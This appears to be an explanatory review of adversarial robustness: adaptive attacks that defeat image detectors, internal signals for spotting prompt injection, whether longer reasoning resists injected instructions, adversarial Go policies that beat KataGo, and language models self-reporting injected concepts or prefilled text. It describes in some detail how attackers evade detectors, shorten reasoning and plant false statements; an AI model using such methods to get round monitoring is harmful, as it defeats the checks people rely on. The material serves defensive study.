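An attack on a detector can fail because the detector is good or because the attack is weak. In 2022 Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish the two in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They replace the classifier's last layer with a two-way layer, trained so that at least one image within the perturbation budget gets the other label without setting off the detector. They then run the attack from the original evaluation. Because a solution exists, an attack that can't find it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Another version of the test reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find an image that sets off the detector. An attack that ignores the detector should fail this version.

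For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed the test. One of these defences was a detector by Yang and others that reads internal activations, with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The attack in its original evaluation targeted only the classifier and found the planted solutions 26% of the time in one version of the test and 63% in the other. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also moved the image's activations towards those of an ordinary image, and robust accuracy fell below 12%.

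More recent detectors also lose most of their advantage when the attacker targets them. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) introduced U-CAN, which adds small networks to a classifier's inner layers to separate the categories more sharply, then passes the results to an existing detector. The paper compares U-CAN with other methods by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. The table gives averages over three image datasets and three classifiers. Ranges in the adaptive column cover two perturbation budgets.

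| What the detector checks | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whether several layers agree on the category | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Nearest neighbours at several layers | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Whether the label survives compression and reconstruction by a network | 88.9 | 66.6–66.9 |
| Whether the label survives removal of faint frequency patterns | 86.4 | 54.8–55.8 |
| Whether the label survives shuffling patches of the image | 65.3 | 59.4–60.5 |
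| Agreement between layers, with U-CAN | 90.1 | 70.0 |

A detector that flagged every image would get an F1 score of 66.7 if half of the images were attacks, as they appear to have been here. Most of the adaptive scores are close to or below that, even though Mizrahi and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the same results.

The patch-shuffling result is an exception, because the adaptive attack seems to have added nothing. It was a modified version of one of the fixed attacks, and the detector already averaged 59.9 and 60.4 at the two budgets against the unmodified version alone. On ImageNet photographs read by a vision transformer, the detector scored 98.6 against both attacks, so the result is better evidence about the modification than about the detector.

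### Two detectors from 2026

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images at once. The operator keeps a reference set of clean images and compares each incoming batch with it on two statistics, one measuring how widely the images' features are spread and the other how each image's features vary when the detector adds random noise to the image. To set the threshold, the method pools the batch with the reference set and divides the pool at random many times. It raises an alarm if the original division gives a larger difference than 95% of the random ones. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% if clean batches come from the same source as the reference set.

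The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 batches flagged at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Every image in these batches was adversarial. The adaptive attacker tried to cause misreadings while keeping the relevant statistic small.

| Statistic | 10 images, fixed attack | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, fixed attack | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
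| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| Both combined (USAD) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

These are the best adaptive results among the detectors discussed here. The combination holds up surprisingly well, given that the attacker can suppress either part. Satisfying both at once may really be hard, or the optimizer may have handled the combined statistic poorly, as happened in the first attack on the randomized copies.

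The attacker can also evade USAD more easily by sending fewer adversarial images. Under a fixed attack, USAD flagged 90% of 50-image batches when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. Someone who needs just one misreading can hide one altered image among ordinary traffic. USAD also doesn't identify which image is adversarial, and a harmless change in the kind of photographs people send can trigger a false alarm.

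GraphRectify is a probe that reads a classifier's activations at four depths and does not have to be fully rebuilt when the classifier changes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the part that combines the four sets of activations and retrain only the parts that connect it to the new classifier. Their final tests all use attacks aimed at both the classifier and the probe, so there is no fixed-attack figure for comparison. The AUROC averaged 0.877 over three datasets, compared with 0.840 for a probe trained from scratch. The attacks did cause misreadings, as the classifier was right on only 9% of the attacked images. With the alarm threshold set at a probability of 0.5, the probe correctly classified 71% of images as clean or attacked.

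There are signs that a better attack would lower these figures. The one-step attack evaded the probe best, with an AUROC of 0.836, while a 100-step attack did worst, at 0.912, even though more computation should help an attacker. One likely reason is that the objective gave equal weight to the classifier's loss and the probe's loss. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, and raising it from 10 to 15 gains nothing useful once the label is wrong. But that increase counts for more in this objective than reducing the probe's loss from 4 to 0. The longer attacks may have used their extra steps to keep raising the classifier's loss on inputs it already misread. Trying several weights, or capping the classifier's term, would have made the test more convincing.

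### When stability adds something to confidence

An October 2026 analysis by Kalita and Singh explains why stability tests add little on ordinary images but can help under attack. Suppose a mild change to the image lowers the winning logit by a and raises a rival by b. The label can flip only if a + b is at least as large as the winner's original lead. Since a + b can't exceed √2 times the total distance that the logits move, a flip requires

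lead of the winning logit ≤ √2 × distance the logits move

With a lead of 3, for example, the logits must move by at least 2.1. Because the original logits already show the lead, stability adds information only if wrong readings move further than right ones that start from the same logits. On clean images they hardly did. Among images with similar leads, the distance moved predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The stability test added little to what confidence had already shown, and took 8 to 15 times as long.

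An attack changes this by making the lead misleading. In the test mentioned earlier, where softmax confidence did worse than chance, Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers without trying to evade any detector. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Stability under six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
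| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Movement of features under the same changes | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Stability tests work less well when the attack is allowed larger perturbations, probably because it can push the image further past the decision boundary, where mild changes no longer bring it back across. Measuring how far those changes move the image's features works better than counting how often they change its label.

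Stability also helped with images that contained heavy random noise but no attack. Blurring the image was the most useful check, with an AUROC of 0.88 for finding errors, compared with 0.75 for the lead alone. But a detector that combined stability with confidence needed labelled examples of similar noise to benefit, and the gain was 0.009 when it was trained only on clean images.

Kalita and Singh also tested four of the classifiers with an adaptive attack that added a reward for stability, with weight λ. At a budget of 4/255 and λ = 5, the AUROC of the stability score fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacked images were still misread. They conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the classifier or keep the reading stable, but rarely both.

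The objective probably explains much of that result. It rewards the altered copies for matching the image's current label, which at the start is usually correct. With a weight of 5, this reward outweighs the rest of the objective, which pushes away from the correct label. Most images therefore kept their correct label, and the AUROC of 0.09 mainly describes images the classifier still read correctly. At λ = 1, the attack caused misreadings 70% of the time at 4/255 and 86% at 8/255, with an AUROC of 0.67 at both budgets. An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a wrong label and pushing every copy towards it, much as Carlini and Wagner did with the randomized networks. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger objectives and do not claim robustness.

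### Signals of injected text

Internal signals can also help detect prompt injection, but different signals measure different things. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI compared five signals on two open language models. They tested each model on 2,000 prompts with injected instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format, and separated the attacks the model followed from those it resisted. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

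| Signal | Qwen3.6: followed | Qwen3.6: resisted | Gemma 4: followed | Gemma 4: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to spot injected text (PIShield) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attack-related concepts in the activations (J-Lens) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention moving from the user's task to outside text (Attention Tracker) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Outside text represented like a system instruction (Role Confusion) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
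| Probe trained on agents that had met an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious command to ignore all previous instructions produces a strong signal of an attack but is also easy for the model to refuse. The other three detectors were better at detecting attacks that worked. Attention Tracker measures how much attention the model gives to the outside text, compared with the user's task, just before it answers. A model has to use the injected text to follow it, which may explain why this signal did best on successful attacks.

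Other work supports distinguishing whether an injection is present from whether it succeeds. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Qin and others in which a probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.00 but predicted which would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.71. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.95.

The differences may partly reflect the wording, length or source of the attacks. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge this, and cite studies in which probes seemed to detect injections but could have relied on the prompt's source dataset or the position of the text, the same problem as the blank frame around the digits. Gupta and Tembey also strengthened some attacks to make the models comply more often, but never used the detectors' scores to do it. Even the 0.95 for Attention Tracker is therefore a result against attackers who weren't trying to evade it. All the attacks were instructions,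 and signals like these may not respond to a false statement that gives no instruction, such as a claim that the finance director has approved an invoice.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Several of these methods work well against an attacker who reuses an existing adversarial example or runs a standard attack without considering the detector. They are also useful against attacks that barely flip the label. An attacker who knows about the detector has to write a suitable objective, tune it and often make a larger change to the input.

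Keeping the detector's parameters secret added little protection in a test by Carlini and Wagner. They trained their own copy of the detector with the extra "adversarial" category, using different training images from the defender's. Attacks on the copy also fooled the original 98% of the time, the same rate as without the detector, and needed a change only 4% larger.

Randomizing the network did the most to increase how much an attacker had to change an image. An attack has to work on many versions of the network at once, which makes it about as hard as a transfer attack even for someone who knows every parameter. On CIFAR-10 the changes were still invisible, but on handwritten digits they were almost noticeable. Requiring larger changes is therefore most useful when a person also looks at the images.

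## Second looks by the same system: resampling, longer reasoning and deeper search

Suppose a system reads an input five times and reports the most common answer. If each reading has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time:

P(at least 3 of 5 wrong) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If an attacker has built the input so that each reading has a 95% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority of five readings is wrong 99.9% of the time. All five agree on the wrong answer 77% of the time, while five readings of an ordinary input are unanimous only 33% of the time. An operator who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the attacked input more than twice as often as an ordinary one.

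Repetition can fail even without an attacker. A system with a 20% error rate might misread every input a fifth of the time, or it might misread a fifth of the inputs every time. A majority vote over five readings cuts the error rate to 5.8% in the first case but leaves it at 20% in the second. Voting only removes errors that vary between readings, so an attacker has every reason to cause an error that repeats.

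### Sampling a language model repeatedly

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different answers. In self-consistency, the model works through the question several times and reports the most common final answer. The share of samples that agree with that answer serves as a confidence score.

Counting matching answers is harder when the model writes whole sentences, because two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The score is then

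semantic entropy = −[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ]

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks a model ten times whether an invoice still needs approval. Five answers mean yes, three mean no and two mean that the invoice doesn't show it. The semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten answers mean the same thing, it is zero, however differently they are worded. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples.

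On ordinary questions, measuring the entropy of a model's answers across repeated samples is good for catching guesses. A model that has no information about when a minor bridge opened tends to give a different year each time, so the entropy is high. But if the model learned the wrong year in training, it may repeat that year in every sample, and the entropy will be close to zero.

Injected text can have the same effect as a wrongly learned fact. If the supplier adds a line saying that the finance director approved the invoice on Monday, all ten answers may mean that the invoice needs no further approval. The entropy then falls from 1.03 to zero, so the attack makes the answer look more reliable.

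When a model chooses from a fixed list without reasoning first, resampling adds no information beyond the probabilities it already reports. For example, gpt-6-luna gave the hijacked sports article an 80% probability of being world news. Five samples would have produced a majority for world news 94% of the time, and a thousand would only have closely approximated the 80%.

One advantage of resampling over scores computed from a model's internal activations is that an attacker has to change what the model is likely to write. Khanmohammadi and colleagues pushed internal scores below chance on Gemma-3-12B while its sampled answers varied no more than usual. A score based on those samples would probably have kept working, but the attack didn't target such a score. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the randomized image detector did target repeated readings, and it nearly always worked.

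### Longer reasoning about suspicious text

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This could help more than resampling, because a later step can correct an earlier one. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer.

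In one set of tests, each prompt contained a maths problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in the passage, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model, which studied its failed attempts and tried again, up to 25 times. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the target model was using to answer a question.

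A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate rose at first as reasoning increased, presumably because the model needed some computation to do the extra multiplication. Longer reasoning also gave little protection when the attacker reworded a harmful request until it looked acceptable. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules about which requests are acceptable.

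An attacker can also try to cut the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues call this the "think less" attack, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor can flag unusually short reasoning as a possible sign of the attack.

These were OpenAI's own models, but Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in 12 open models. They controlled reasoning length by cutting the reasoning off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" if the model was about to finish early. The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000 tokens.

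The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for unsafe content in the reasoning itself. By that measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for something unsafe to appear. If the chance is at least p per token, then over L tokens

P(unsafe content appears) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

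If each reasoning token has an independent 0.01% chance of leading the model to write out an injected instruction, the chance that this happens at least once is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The model can still reject the instruction after writing it out, so its final answers don't necessarily get worse. The danger is greater if the model can use tools while it reasons, since it might act on the instruction before reaching the right conclusion.

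In the successful tests, the prompt told the model which text to distrust, and the attacker couldn't change that rule. The maths problem was also still there to solve. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply the rule. A false statement is harder to deal with than an instruction. A model might reason that an invoice is poor evidence of its own approval, but it can then only decline to answer.

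### Longer reasoning about a misread image

A language model reasons about an image only from the vision encoder's output, so the error can enter before the reasoning starts. If an attacker could make the encoder's output for a panda identical to its output for a gibbon, the language model could not tell the two apart, however long it reasoned. Real attacks achieve only a rough match, so some evidence of the panda may remain in the output.

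Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning improved its accuracy only a little. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% before levelling off.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked image. They took three related models that had received different amounts of adversarial training and tested them on 200 Attack-Bard pictures, with 30 possible labels for each. The table shows accuracy with and without written reasoning.

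| Adversarial training | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped the model with heavy adversarial training about as much on attacked images as on clean ones, but the attack hardly affected that model. The model with no adversarial training gained 12.5 points on clean images and 6.5 on attacked ones. Two much larger models without such training also gained less on attacked images, and one of them, with 90 billion parameters, gained only half a point. These differences are small for a sample of 200 images, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that adversarial training makes reasoning more useful.

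A second experiment gives stronger evidence. A white-box attacker altered pictures to produce a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a soccer ball. The prompt stated that the ball was round and told the model to trust the text over the picture. This is closer to an independent check than to a second look, because the user has supplied the right answer in words. With a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, repeating the statement five times instead of leaving it out raised the average number of attack steps needed from 25 to 63 for the model with heavy adversarial training. For the model with no adversarial training, the number rose only from 6.2 to 7.4, so that model could barely use the right answer even when it was supplied.

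McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens produced significant gains on attacked images only after the researchers had hardened the model's vision encoder with adversarial training. Given a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, then stated that it was absent and gave the wrong answer. Some evidence of the snout had apparently got through the original encoder, but the model dismissed it while reasoning.

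Newer commercial models did no better when Nie and colleagues tested them in September 2026. They ran their image attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, and more effort did not consistently reduce its success on either model. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% of the time with high effort. One altered picture failed to fool the model when it answered directly, but with high effort the model described the scene the attacker had chosen. The six-point rise is too small to show that reasoning makes these attacks more successful in general, but it is a poor result for a defence that uses much more computation.

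### The Go program that misjudged a ring of stones

Go is a much more demanding test of second looks, because Go programs examine thousands of possible continuations before each move. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, is far stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo then searches possible continuations, using the same network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position.

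Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradients. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak, early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

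The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained another attacker. The new one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, and then captured the whole ring. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo rated the ring as safe.

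For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. In some games it swung wildly beforehand, which might have served as a warning, but it more often held steady at 99%. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

The attacker lost to human amateurs, and it beat KataGo only because it had learned where KataGo's judgement failed. The table shows how often the attacker won against the original version of KataGo, which did not have the rule about passing.

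| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move. The last two rows are approximate because they come from 50 games each. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. More search did help, but it would take too long for most purposes.

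Deeper search helped so little because it relies on the network whose judgement is wrong. Suppose KataGo looks at 4,096 future positions. In 99% of them the ring is still standing, and the network puts the chance of winning at 99% in each. In the other 1%, the ring has been captured and the estimate is 1%. The average is still 98%. The search can concentrate on the capture after finding it, but the network's estimates do little to steer it there. Nearly all of the 4,096 evaluations repeat the same mistake, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

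### Why other programs lost to the same play

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team did much better after studying the attacker's games and learning to build the ring himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the method to beat several more programs.

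Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Many experts had said beforehand that even one win would be a success. The versions of KataGo differed, so the comparison is loose, but the ring was clearly far more effective against KataGo than ordinary skill.

CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* notes that such positions rarely come up in games between people. A player who wants one can still create it reliably. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the program had learned to judge a group's safety from local patterns, and that this failed for large rings. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so the design itself might have caused the failure.

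Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted to it still won 78% of games with a ring, even when the program used 65,536 visits per move.

That leaves self-play as the most likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. All these programs either learned mainly through self-play or used designs closely related to those of programs that did. If a program wrongly rates rings as safe, so does its opponent, and neither is likely to attack one. Millions of practice games can therefore leave the mistake uncorrected, for much the same reason that thousands of search visits do.

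### Training against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo had improved enough to win all 50 games against the original attacker with just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

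Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and also tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defended version. The figure for December 2023 at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research group behind the work.

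| Defended version | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |

The table shows that none of the defences removed the weakness. It doesn't show whether KataGo became easier or harder to beat over time, because the attackers differ from row to row. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo usually beat every attacker it had already met, as long as it used at least 16 visits. The next attacker then changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find each variant of the attack about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn the variants more or less one at a time.

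Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't involve a ring. It could lead the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

Defensive training made extra search more useful. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round version of KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. However, the attacker that still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits came from the ninth round and was trained with about a quarter of the computation spent on the nine-round version.

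## Asking a language model whether it has been misled

Unlike KataGo, a language model can answer questions about its own judgement, such as how sure it is of an answer or whether something has interfered with it. Anyone using the model can ask these questions with almost no effort, even if it is a commercial model whose maker doesn't reveal probabilities or activations. But the reply is more text from the same model, computed from the same input.

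### Three ways of asking

An operator can ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. The model can give both at once or reason first. It can also give a percentage for each step of its reasoning, or answer several times so that the operator can average the percentages. Researchers evaluate these percentages like any other confidence score, by calibration error or AUROC.

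Another way is to show the model the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probabilities of those two words:

P(true) = P("true") / [P("true") + P("false")]

If "true" has a probability of 0.72 and "false" 0.18, the score is 0.80. The score differs from the probability of the answer itself. When a right answer has many possible wordings, each may have a low probability even though "true" has a high one.

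The operator can also ask the model directly, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Scoring the answers requires both the detection rate, which is the share of tampered cases where the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of untouched cases where it answers yes. A model that always answers yes detects every tampered case, so some researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of untouched cases where the model correctly answers no. Such a model scores 50% on this measure.

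A yes-or-no question needs a further control, because the tampering can itself make a model more likely to answer yes. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy appeared to be as high as 97.3%.

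They then repeated the injections with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the setting with the highest accuracy, the injection raised the logit for "yes", relative to "no", by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Without an injection, "no" led by 3.96, so the probability of "yes" rose from about 2% to 32%, counting only those two words. But the injection raised the relative logit by about the same amount, 3.22, on the unrelated questions.

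Asking the model to locate the injection avoids this problem. Hahami and colleagues told the same model that one of ten sentences carried an injected thought and asked which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, but only when they injected the thought in an early layer. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

### Self-assessment without an attacker

Much of the case for asking goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which reported that larger models gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities that their own answers were correct, provided the questions were in a suitable format. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The questions were not written to mislead the models, so the results concern accidental errors.

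A model may contain information about its likely errors and still answer when it should decline. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures the rate at which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

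This rate differs greatly among the leading models of late 2026, which suggests that it depends a lot on how developers train a model to handle doubt.

Nobody was trying to mislead the models in this test. A cautious model may decline to say whether the finance director approved an invoice if the invoice doesn't mention approval. A fraudulent supplier can add a line saying the director approved it, which removes the omission that would have made the model decline.

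### Reporting an injected concept

A model might still detect that something has interfered with its processing. Researchers test this by creating the interference themselves, so that they know what a correct report would be.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern on some trials and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and then named the right concept. If it had named the concept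 first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The same injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so the bias in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't explain this result.

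The model did much worse without a hint. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. An operator who doesn't know what has gone wrong can't give the model a hint about what kind of interference to look for.

Wording had an even larger effect in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, February 2026), which tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked about it. Any sign of the injection therefore had to come from what the model had stored about that exchange. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" as the next word was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.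 When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only 0.8% without one.

The injections barely moved the answers to simple factual questions but moved the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. General uncertainty may therefore account for part of the rise. It can't account for all of the rise, because the model's internal signals also identified several of the nine concepts far more often than chance, though never cats or bread.

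The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The Qwen model did best, at 84%, with a vague question and meaningless filler text. An operator would therefore have to find the right wording for each model by trial and error, using known disturbances.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) traces how detection works inside another open model, Gemma3-27B. A group of features in the later layers promotes the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress that group, which allows the model to answer "yes". The circuit appears only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, detection appeared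 once training used pairs of better and worse responses, but not with training on good examples alone.

Post-training also seems to suppress reports, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. At those rates, if one input in a hundred carried a disturbance, only about 8% of the alarms would be real. A small trained adjustment did better, raising detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without adding false alarms.

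A disturbance can also affect a model without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable in its activations where the answer formed. The model could learn to name the state without error, but before that training, direct questions produced no more reports of it than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

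### Recognizing altered output

Lindsey put a random word into models' replies, a technique called prefilling, and then asked the models whether they had meant to say it. They usually answered that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the word's concept into the activations before the reply began, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect. The model apparently compares the word with a trace of what it was about to say. This check is useful against someone who can change only the word, but someone who can also change the trace can defeat it.

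Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put the same question to ten open models after an attack. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the prompts were harmful requests. The researchers supplied the opening of a compliant answer, let the model continue it, and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Some models accept or disown almost anything, so the researchers measured

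recognition gap = P(model claims the answer | no prefill) − P(model claims the answer | prefill)

Among prompts where the prefill changed whether the model refused, the models claimed to have intended an average of 25.3% of the prefilled answers. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points, but still claimed to have intended 12.7% of its prefilled answers. The smallest models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, had small or negative gaps.

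Rewording the question could erase the gap. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, Qwen3-14B almost always answered no, with or without a prefill, and its gap was zero.

When models disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety rules or refusal. Removing the refusal direction brought the gap close to zero, even though the same kind of edit had made Gemma better at reporting injected concepts. Removing a random direction often reduced the gap too, so refusal is probably not the whole explanation. The models seem to have inferred that they would not normally write something harmful, but they could not make that inference from an incorrect statement about an invoice.

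Nguyen and colleagues also trained models to answer the question about intention correctly. The training could improve their accuracy on that question but not on the one about tampering, and it made the prefill attack more successful on most models.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, to avoid harmful content. For each model, they kept only questions it answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other choice. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared in the reply or conversation, and none of the untouched text. With the strongest prompting, it flagged 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

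Some of this ability depended on style and formatting. In a test on longer transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden tags that the testing software had left in messages as a clue, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding transcripts it saw, including most of its own successful ones, so its correct detections in that test are little evidence of this ability.

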